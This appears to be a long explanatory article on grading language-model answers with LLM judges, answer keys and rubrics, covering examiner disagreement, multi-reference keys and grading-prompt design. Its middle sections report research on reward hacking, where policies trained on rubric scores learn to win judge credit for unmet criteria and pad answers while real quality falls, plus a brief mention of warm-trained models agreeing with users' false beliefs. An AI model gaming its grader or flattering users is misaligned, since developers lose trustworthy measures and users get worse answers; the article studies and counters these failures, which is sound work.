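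The essay was about whether a company had to pay for a deal made by a director. It reached the right conclusion and cited section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, but it didn't name section 1023/1, the exception for people who act in good faith, which is decisive in the gold answer. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which range applies when an answer leaves out a decisive section. The first examiner thought the omission made the reasoning unusable. The other two thought the essay had made the point without citing the section.

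The examiners also disagreed on two other essays with the same omission, which got 1, 7 and 7 points and 2, 6 and 6.5 points. Agreement across all 15 answers was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows for more than two graders. Without these three essays, it was 0.73. A joint practice session beforehand might have exposed the disagreement and let the examiners settle it, but they didn't have one.

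Akarajaradwong and colleagues then gave the same material to 26 language models. On the three disputed essays, 22 models gave average scores of 5 or more, three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3. Nano's scores were erratic, though, and it gave one of the essays 5.5. Scores from the three models the team studied in most detail agreed far more than the examiners' scores did, with an alpha of 0.77. Without the gold answer, the models' alpha fell to 0.47.

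The key made the judges more consistent but hid a real dispute among the examiners. A developer who chose the judge that best matched the average examiner would get the majority's reading without knowing that another existed. Akarajaradwong and colleagues emphasise that no model reproduced the minority reading, but this should be treated with caution because the minority was one examiner and the dispute concerned three essays with the same omission. Many of the models' scores were also in the middle. For the first essay, the three closely studied models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5, which match neither the majority's scores nor the minority's.

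The examiners agreed that the essay omitted section 1023/1, and the three closely studied models named the omission in all nine of their explanations for the disputed essays. Almost any grader checking claim by claim would therefore have reached the same verdict. But the gold answer didn't specify how many points to deduct for the omission. The key needs a weight or a rule for that, and choosing one means deciding what the exam is meant to reward.

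The older paper *JudgeLM* (2023) presents this as an advantage. It describes a judge trained to use reference answers, so that users could change its preferences by changing the reference, without retraining it. A key can therefore represent an evaluator's policy as well as a fact. This is useful if everyone knows whose policy it is, but misleading if the score looks like a measurement of legal ability when it depends on which examiner wrote the rule.

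### Using more than one reference

Using several references should reduce the number of true statements missing from the key. Suppose each reference contains 30% of the true statements that a good summary might make, and the judge accepts a statement if any reference supports it. If the writers chose their facts independently, one reference would leave out 70% of those statements, four together would leave out 24%, and ten together would leave out 3%.

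Most writers include the main events, so extra references mostly repeat the same facts. Covering the less prominent facts takes many more references than it would if writers chose independently. Adding references also brings the key closer to the contents of the article, which is already available, so it makes more sense to check truth against the article itself.

Multiple references are more useful for judging coverage. A fact that four of five writers include is probably important, while one that only one writer includes may be optional. Evaluators could weight each fact by this count, which would be less arbitrary than asking a model to label facts as vital.

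*References Matter* (2025) tested sets of references on three summarisation datasets. With more references, the scores became more stable and matched human judgments better. With only a few references, scores from ROUGE, which counts shared words, depended so heavily on which references were chosen that the ranking of systems could change. But the study tested automatic metrics, not language models following a grading prompt. No one appears to have repeated the FRANK experiment with several references, so it is unknown how many of the false positives the extra references would remove.

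A list of accepted answers is a simpler fix for questions with short answers, but no list could cover every good summary of an article. If the key for a short question includes both "the Netherlands" and "Holland", the judge doesn't have to decide whether they are the same. Such a list only has to cover different ways of giving one answer, so it can be nearly complete, especially if someone adds valid answers that turn up during grading.

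Several keys wouldn't resolve the dispute over the bar exam either. If the strict and the lenient examiners each wrote a key and the essay got the higher of the two scores, it would always get the lenient one. Averaging the three examiners' scores gives 5.3, a grade that none of them thought the essay deserved. An evaluator could report a score under each reading to show that the result depends on which one is used, but if the exam has to pass or fail the candidate, someone still has to choose a reading.

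## Rising rubric scores and falling answer quality

A rubric avoids the trouble that a single reference summary causes, because many different answers can meet the same criteria. But bad answers can also meet the criteria, or appear to. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained models on rubric scores and found that judges credited criteria the responses didn't meet, and that responses that did meet more criteria were often worse overall.

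### One judge for the reward and three to check it

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. A judge read the response and the whole rubric, and marked each criterion as met or not met. The reward was

> reward = (weight of good features present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight of all criteria

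The formula allows negative weights for criteria that describe faults, but these rubrics had no such criteria. The few criteria about faults instead required their absence, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

For each subject, the team trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses with the same rubrics and prompt. The panel's scores were never part of the reward. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both.

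The panel is clearly a better grader than GPT-4o mini, but perhaps no better than gpt-oss-120b. When compared with experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 (an F1 averaged over "met" and "not met"), gpt-oss-120b 80.2, and GPT-4o mini 76.3. So it is hard to know which is right when the panel disagrees with gpt-oss-120b. The team counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, which makes the counts of wrong credits more cautious.

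### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that the panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. With GPT-4o mini, the share for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

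These are shares of new credits, not of all credits. They include cases where a judge reversed its verdict on a borderline response, so they would be well above zero even if the policy had learnt nothing. They can also rise because real improvements have become rare. But the scores themselves show the same problem. In the medical run with the weak judge, the judge's own score kept climbing, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The score on HealthBench, the test with doctors' rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316.

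The team sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. This table shows how they differ, using invented responses to one criterion from the collection. To meet the criterion, a response must state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | A response that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." (It doesn't mention dilution.) |
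| Treating something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy because the body makes so much extra fluid." |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the claim | 29.4% | "Pregnancy brings major changes to the blood, including a greater need for iron." |

In all three cases, the judge failed to check entailment, since someone could accept the response and still reject the criterion. A judge can easily make this mistake by using background knowledge of physiology to fill in what the response left out. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it accepted a claim about NASA that wasn't in the text.

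The judge's instructions were to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it was met, so the first kind of error violated them. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric grading in general and not from one model's weaknesses. That seems plausible, although one model described every error and a smaller version of it sorted the descriptions, which could make the mix look more uniform than it is.

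### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

A stronger judge reduces these errors, but answers that do better on the rubric can still be judged worse without it. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

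The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model improved only on completeness. Its answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

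In all four runs, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A stronger training judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Much of the decline therefore came from the judge's mistakes, but correcting them wasn't enough to prevent it. Even in science with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons.

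### What the rubrics reward

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table shows how often the policy met each kind before and after training.

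| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves something out or avoids it | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

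Scores rose most for disclaimers and topic mentions, which are probably the easiest to add without knowing the answer. Scores for specific facts, which carried half the weight, rose much less.

A rubric like this works much like nugget recall, because an extra paragraph might raise the score and rarely lowers it. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine give credit for including a particular point, and one gives credit for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that includes three of the nine points scores 4/10. A longer answer that includes five but also makes a false statement scores 5/10, so training makes the longer answer more likely.

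*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a rubric from the same collection that takes this to an extreme. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and the answer is between 1 and 4 years. Of the rubric's 16 criteria, one requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", one a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, one the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and one at least two uses of each of two synonyms for the injury. Another requires a brief, direct statement without unnecessary verbosity. A policy that ignored that criterion and pursued the rest would score very well, but no parent would want to read its answer.

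The policy's prompt doesn't include these criteria, so it has to guess them. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75. The best score from training with the weak judge, without the rubric in the prompt, was 0.38. The untrained model could evidently write most of what the rubrics required, but it needed to be given the criteria. Without them, mentioning everything that might be required is a sensible strategy, and it makes answers long.

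The team says the evidence for this explanation is correlational. On a given question, answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but the team didn't change the balance of a rubric and retrain the policy. HealthBench offers a rough comparison, because its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to faults. On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating from judges without a rubric fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and its answers lengthened less. However, doctors wrote those rubrics and the policy never trained on them, so the balance isn't the only difference.

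The study also trained only one policy per setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly addresses this by finding the same pattern in three runs each of two newer policies, with different judges. Training on RubricHub's medical rubrics raised its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. The policy's score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that doctors had agreed on, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", one trained policy replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

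### What a judge without the rubric can catch

A rubric can penalise only the faults that someone anticipated. A holistic judge can mark an answer down for being bloated or misleading even if nobody anticipated that, and in this case it caught what the rubric had missed. The same models had just preferred the trained policy when grading with the rubric, so they were able to detect the faults, but the rubric had directed them to other criteria.

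The prompt for this holistic scoring included a good deal of guidance, however. Judges had to give an overall score, freely weighing the qualities in the table above. They also had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The trained policy's answers were much like that long list. The instruction is reasonable for medical advice, but judges given a vaguer prompt, or one that favored depth and detail, might have preferred the longer answers.

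The correctness ratings should be read with the same caution. The scale gave 7 to an answer with no false claims, 5 to one with one or two, and 3 to one with three or four. An answer that is nearly three times as long will therefore lose marks even if the same share of its claims is false. This may explain much of the fall in the ratings, since answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims but did not have a higher error rate. Even at the same error rate, a long answer with six false claims is worse for a patient than a short one with two.

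Holistic judges can also disagree completely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate policy for each of four subjects, then had two judges choose, without a rubric, between each policy's answers and the untrained model's. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
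| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, one judge nearly always chose the trained policy and the other nearly always chose the untrained model. A developer who had used only one judge would have been confident in whichever conclusion that judge supported. The writing results show that training on a rubric doesn't always make answers worse, at least according to these judges.

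A holistic score therefore seems more useful as a warning than as a measurement. If it falls while the rubric score rises, someone should read the answers. It should also stay out of the reward. A rise in the holistic score doesn't prove that the answers improved, since the policies that Liu and colleagues trained learnt to get high scores even from judges not used in their training.

### The problem with adding up criteria

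*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to how the reward combines the criteria. In a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the one decision that matters by collecting several easy points. The paper tested this without any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from paraphrasing an answer without altering its meaning.

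The paper then kept the criteria and changed only how it converted them into a reward. The table shows the scores on the criteria the doctors agreed on, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 36.7 |
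| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 |

Having the judge read the list and then give one overall score worked about as well as the paper's own method, shown in the last row. In the 2025 *Rubrics as Rewards* paper, single ratings also beat the weighted sum. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in quality.

But none of these rewards came close to the untrained model's 54.1. The best recovered less than 40% of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, could account for much of the rest. The two explanations also fit together, because a weighted sum does most harm when the rubric rewards easy additions.

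Grouping has a risk that the paper doesn't discuss. A group of criteria that must all hold is one large compound criterion, and the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. Grouping still helped with the judge used here, but with a weaker judge this error might cancel much of the benefit.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria when calculating the reward at every training step. It ignores the same criteria for all responses to a question so that they remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then earns no reward on the steps where that criterion is ignored. The method requires no changes to the rubric and no extra calls to the judge.

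The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token, graded the models on tests outside the training data. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score in 600 steps | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
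| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA (science) | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| ResearchQA (science) | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In both subjects, stopping the run without dropout at its best step would have scored higher than the late average with dropout. But the training judge's score keeps rising, so finding that step requires some other signal.

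Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that doesn't require an outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

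The smaller gains from dropout are uncertain because nearly every result comes from a single run. The team repeated only one ordinary dropout setting, in medicine, with the 4-billion-parameter policy and half the criteria dropped. It averaged 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second. The run without dropout averaged 23.2%, so the second run showed no gain. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs, which makes them harder to attribute to chance.

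Dropping criteria one at a time also works poorly when a rubric contains near-copies, as the one on nursemaid's elbow does, because the model can still earn points for the same trick under the remaining copy. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and both subjects. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with two runs of each method, and it compares only the later runs. In the earlier runs, the variant scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

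Dropout can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. If no criterion penalises false statements, no random subset of the criteria will penalise them either.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method meant to find the gaps in advance. The method starts with a model-written rubric for a question and then repeats a short cycle.

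1. **Attack.** A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but still fail the task, and says what is wrong with it.
2. **Confirm.** A judge checks the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, another judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
3. **Repair.** A model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact.

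The cycle runs at most seven times and stops after three rounds without a change. In one example, an answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until a repair adds a check on the location.

The confirmation step uses a judge without the rubric to find what the rubric misses. Mahmoud and colleagues did much the same, but the confirmation step happens before any training. The task is also easier than rating overall quality, because the judge only has to decide whether one described fault is present and harmful.

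On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly by the same model and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers (71.7%), and when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad (72.8%). The repairs mostly improved existing criteria instead of adding new ones. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

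The team also trained three policies on 2,000 real user questions, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The team acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the policies gamed their rewards less. The main tests used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the paper doesn't track rubric scores and independent quality during training to see whether they diverge. The wins still held after adjustments for length and style, and the policies also improved on HealthBench-Hard, which is unrelated to the training questions.

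After the repair in the Paris example, an answer could still give the wrong population or the wrong river. The cycle closes only the gaps that the attacker finds, and the policy may find others during training.

### Penalising faults and requiring a correct answer

Because the rubrics cover so little about faults, adding negative criteria is the obvious fix, and Mahmoud and colleagues name it as a next step. There is little evidence so far that it works. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that negative constraints can reduce gaming, and Yang, Guo and colleagues mention a method called RIFL that adds a fixed set of negative criteria to every rubric, but neither paper tests the idea.

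*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the closest test. Each of its rewritten groups ends with a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for the whole group. Removing these conditions lowered the score on the doctors' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, a small difference given how much the runs varied. In the test on edited answers, recommending a needless, risky procedure did not lower the reward under the ordinary weighted sum but lowered it by 5.8 points under the new one. The conditions therefore seem to penalise the faults they describe, though their effect on the trained policy was modest.

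A broad negative criterion, such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements," covers every false claim, including those nobody foresaw, but the judge must rely on its own medical knowledge to apply it, as it would without an answer key. A narrow criterion, such as not recommending aspirin for a young child with a fever, is much easier to check but catches only that one mistake.

When a question has a definite final answer, the reward can also depend on whether that answer is correct. *LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long texts and gave rubric credit only when the final answer was correct. The model's average test score was 59.0, compared with 57.1 when every response could earn rubric credit. Without the condition, the combined reward was higher even though both of its parts were lower, because wrong answers also received rubric points, and the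 model increasingly listed names from the text that resembled those in the key. A question about a baby's fever has no such final answer to check, so the rubric alone has to describe good advice.

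## Writing a grading prompt around an answer key

Even when a question has a definite answer, the grading prompt has to define what counts as a match. *Beyond Case Law*, the study of questions about fire-safety statutes, used a very short prompt. It gave GPT-4o the question, the official answer and a model's answer, and told it to return 1 if the model's answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise.

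That is a reasonable start, and a few changes make it much more precise. For example, the question might be "Who led the first human-to-human heart transplant, and when and where did it take place?" The reference answer is that Christiaan Barnard led it at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. Here are two invented responses.

> **Response A:** Christiaan Barnard led it in December 1967, at the Cape Town hospital where he worked.
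>
> **Response B:** This landmark operation took place at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. The surgeon was Norman Shumway, whose research had made heart transplants possible, although some accounts credit Christiaan Barnard.

A is right but doesn't name the hospital. B is fluent and precise but names the wrong surgeon. The table shows every grade a careful judge could defend after each change to the prompt. These grades come from reading the instructions closely, not from running a model.

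| Prompt | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Key split into three claims | 1, 2 or 3 of 3 | 2 or 3 of 3 |
| Required precision stated | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Direction of the check stated | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| Four labels, half credit for a partial match | 2.5 or 3 | 2, with one contradiction |
| No credit from outside knowledge | 2.5 | 2, with one contradiction |
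| Quotation required | 2.5 | 2, with one contradiction |
| Weighted total computed in code | 0.90 | 0.40, with one contradiction |

### Writing the claims

With the starting prompt, A's grade depends on what "sufficiently comprehensive" means. Splitting the reference into claims replaces that phrase with three smaller questions. The split also makes it harder for the judge to pass a compound statement that only partly matches, the most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

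Splitting alone makes A's grade more uncertain, because "December 1967" may or may not match "3 December 1967". The key has to specify how precise the answer must be.

1. The operation took place on 3 December 1967. *Required: month and year.*
2. It took place at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. *Required: the hospital, not just the city.*
3. Christiaan Barnard led the surgical team. *Required: surname.*

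A now gets credit for the date. A history exam might require the day, so whoever writes the key has to decide what the question should test. A detail that isn't required can still be wrong, so "5 December 1967" should fail even though the month and year are right.

In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) published the instructions they gave a model for writing such keys. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots ask useful clarifying questions before searching the web. The model wrote each key from web pages that a search program had found. Every claim had to be a single checkable statement, with the identifiers of its sources and a weight of 3 (essential), 2 (important) or 1 (supplementary). If the question called for something the sources didn't support, the model recorded it as missing evidence and left it out of the key. Recording the sources takes little effort and lets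 someone settle a dispute about a claim without repeating the research.

### Choosing the direction of the check

A judge that looks for a "match" could find Barnard's name in B and give credit. The prompt should instead have the judge check whether the response entails the claim. Someone who accepts B believes that Shumway led the team, so B gets no credit for the third claim.

This check measures claim recall, which suits the question because the three claims cover everything it asks. A response loses no credit for also naming the patient, Louis Washkansky, but it also loses none for adding that he lived another ten years, when he died after 18 days. Catching that error takes a separate check of the response's own claims against a reliable source.

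Some evidence supports keeping the two checks separate. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026), a benchmark of German law exam cases, cites a method called DeCE that measures precision and recall separately against criteria drawn from a reference answer. On legal questions, DeCE's scores correlated with expert judgement at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a single overall rating.

### Defining the labels

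The judge in *Clarify-Then-Search* labels each claim "full" if the answer includes all the critical details, "partial" if it has the core idea but lacks a critical detail or condition, and "none" if it omits or contradicts the claim.

With those labels, B would get "none" for naming the wrong surgeon, the same as a response that didn't name one. That is fine for a score that only measures coverage, since neither earns credit. But a wrong name is worse for the reader than a missing one, so it makes sense to split "none" into "absent" and "contradicted".

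It is less clear that a contradiction should lower the score. Deducting one point would lower B from 2 to 1, but judges can be bad at spotting contradictions, as the test of RefChecker on legal questions showed. A safer choice is to give no credit and report the number of contradictions next to the score. A developer who has tested the contradiction label and found it reliable could add a penalty.

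### Outside knowledge and quotations

A judge could use outside knowledge of where Barnard worked to decide that A identifies the hospital and give it full credit. Huang and colleagues tell their judge not to award credit based on external knowledge or on what should be true. Under that rule, A gets only partial credit for the hospital. The rule won't always work, since GPT-4o still relied on its own beliefs to some extent when Lee and colleagues told it to grade only by the key.

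Requiring a quotation makes the rule easier to enforce. Before giving a label, the judge copies the words in the response that address the claim, and a program checks that they appear there. If the judge marks A's hospital "full" and quotes "the Cape Town hospital where he worked", a person can easily see the mistake. The program can also catch a judge that quotes the key instead of the response. It doesn't check whether the quotation supports the label, so an empty stock phrase from the response could still pass.

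Asking the judge for a quotation is probably safer than asking for a free explanation, because long reasoning sometimes led GPT-4o not to follow the key. Hiding the question would reduce some false positives, as it did in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, but the judge then couldn't tell what "it" refers to in Response A.

### Computing the total

The judge shouldn't add up the points, because it may make a mistake or adjust the total to fit its overall impression. Huang and colleagues calculate the score from the labels:

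> score = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of weights

A full match earns 1, a partial match 0.5 and anything else 0. With equal weights, A scores 2.5/3 (0.83) and B scores 2/3 (0.67). If the claim about the surgeon has weight 3 and the other two have weight 1, A scores 4.5/5 (0.90) and B scores 2/5 (0.40). Trying different weights requires no new calls to the judge.

Giving partial matches half a point is also a choice. If they earned nothing and the weights were equal, A and B would tie at 0.67. When two systems have close scores, their order may depend on this choice, which is worth checking.

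The finished prompt could read as follows, with the question, the response and the three claims added below it.

> You will see a question, a response and a list of claims. Treat every claim as correct.
>
> For each claim, first copy the exact words in the response that address it, or write "nothing". Then choose one label.
>
> **Full:** anyone who accepts the response has to accept the claim, including every required detail.
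>
> **Partial:** the response commits to the main point of the claim but lacks a required detail.
>
> **Absent:** the response doesn't commit to an answer on this point. Use this label if it lists several possible answers without choosing one.
>
> **Contradicted:** the response commits to something that can't be true if the claim is true.
>
> Don't fill gaps in the response from your own knowledge or from the list of claims. Ignore style and length. Return the claim number, the quotation and the label for each claim. Don't calculate a total.

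A separate call can ask the judge about suspected errors in the key.

### Hedged answers

The last part of the "absent" definition covers responses that give both the key's answer and a conflicting one. Some grading rules are much more lenient and pass an answer if any part of it matches the key. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, has stricter rules. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge, and not attempted if it does neither. The table applies these rules to the question of who led the operation.

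| Response | Any part matches | SimpleQA's grades | Four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was Christiaan Barnard." | pass | correct | full |
| "Either Barnard or Norman Shumway." | pass | incorrect | absent |
| "Shumway, though some accounts credit Barnard." | pass | incorrect | contradicted |
| "I don't know." | fail | not attempted | absent |

The lenient rule passes a response that gives the wrong answer and mentions the right one in passing. This could seriously distort the results of a study like *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which trained five models to respond more warmly and added false beliefs to some of the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On such questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. A reply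 that agreed with the user about London but also mentioned Paris would pass the lenient rule. If warm models hedge like this more often than the originals, the rule would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Giving half credit for lists of possible answers is a poor compromise because it rewards listing over choosing. If a model has narrowed the answer to four equally likely names, picking one earns 0.25 on average. Listing all four earns 0.5, and so does listing twenty names that include them. Giving lists no credit removes this incentive, but the model then scores better on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know, because a guess might be right and a wrong one isn't penalized.

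Penalizing answers that contradict the key would discourage guesses that are unlikely to be right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), which is 50% for a one-point penalty. Another option is to report correct, wrong and missing answers separately, as SimpleQA's grades allow, and let readers decide how much a wrong answer matters.

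### How strict the judge should be

In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers themselves and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). The judge agreed with the human grades on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8%, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. As a result, it passed 62.1% of the answers, while people passed 72.0%.

The paper attributes some wrong rejections to answers that were less specific than the official one and others to answers that were more detailed. Either kind could fail a test of whether an answer is "sufficiently comprehensive" relative to the key. In one example, someone asked whether any open-air vehicle ramps could be exempt from having fire detectors. The official answer cited one possible exemption and advised consulting the fire station. The model listed eight exemptions, including that one, but left out the advice. The judge rejected the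 model's answer, but the human graders accepted it.

If the key had listed its claims separately, someone would have had to decide whether the advice was required. The same is true of an answer that the judge wrongly accepted. The official answer told a military unit to ask the Ministry of National Defense for a date, while the model suggested asking the fire authorities. The human graders marked the model's answer wrong, but the paper's commentary calls its advice sound.

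A more lenient prompt would accept some correct answers that the stricter prompt rejects, but also some wrong ones. If it halved the wrong rejections, it would correct the grades of 5.4% of all answers. Overall agreement would still fall if the additional wrong answers it accepted made up more than 5.4% of all answers, which is about a fifth of the wrong answers in the test. In training, the stricter prompt is probably better even if it lowers agreement somewhat, because the model being trained can exploit false positives. In a comparison of finished models, however, rejecting 15% of correct answers is a serious fault.

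An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can partly correct for them:

> estimated share correct = (share accepted − *a*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, 3.2% in this study, and *b* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, 85.0%. If the judge accepted half of another model's answers, the estimated share of correct answers would be (50 − 3.2) ÷ (85.0 − 3.2), or 57%. The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the other model's answers. That assumption can be badly wrong. Han and colleagues found that a judge without a key accepted far more wrong answers from one system than from the rest.

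Strictness also varies between judges doing the same task. Huang and colleagues had three judges score search results for 518 underspecified queries. The table shows the average share of the key's facts, by weight, that the results contained with no clarifying question and with one from either ERNIE, a Baidu model, or GPT-5.2.

| Judge | No question | ERNIE's question | GPT-5.2's question | Gain from GPT-5.2's question |
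|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 19.4% | 23.5% | 26.5% | 7.0 points |
| GPT | 27.7% | 29.5% | 29.8% | 2.1 points |
| Claude | 32.2% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 2.4 points |

The researchers emphasise that all three judges produce the same order, but the size of the improvement depends on the judge. The gain from GPT-5.2's question is about three times as large with the ERNIE judge as with the others, and the GPT judge puts the two questioners only 0.3 points apart.

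### Testing the judge

The most direct test is to have people label a sample of responses claim by claim and compare their labels with the judge's. At least two people should label each response independently, because a disagreement between them may reveal a gap in the key. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many examiners marked the same law exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The harshest and most generous marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, so a judge that disagrees with one examiner isn't necessarily wrong.

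The sample should include plenty of responses that deserve to fail, especially near misses. If a judge accepts none of 100 wrong answers, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. (The usual rule of thumb for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of wrong answers.) With only ten wrong answers, the limit would be closer to 26%.

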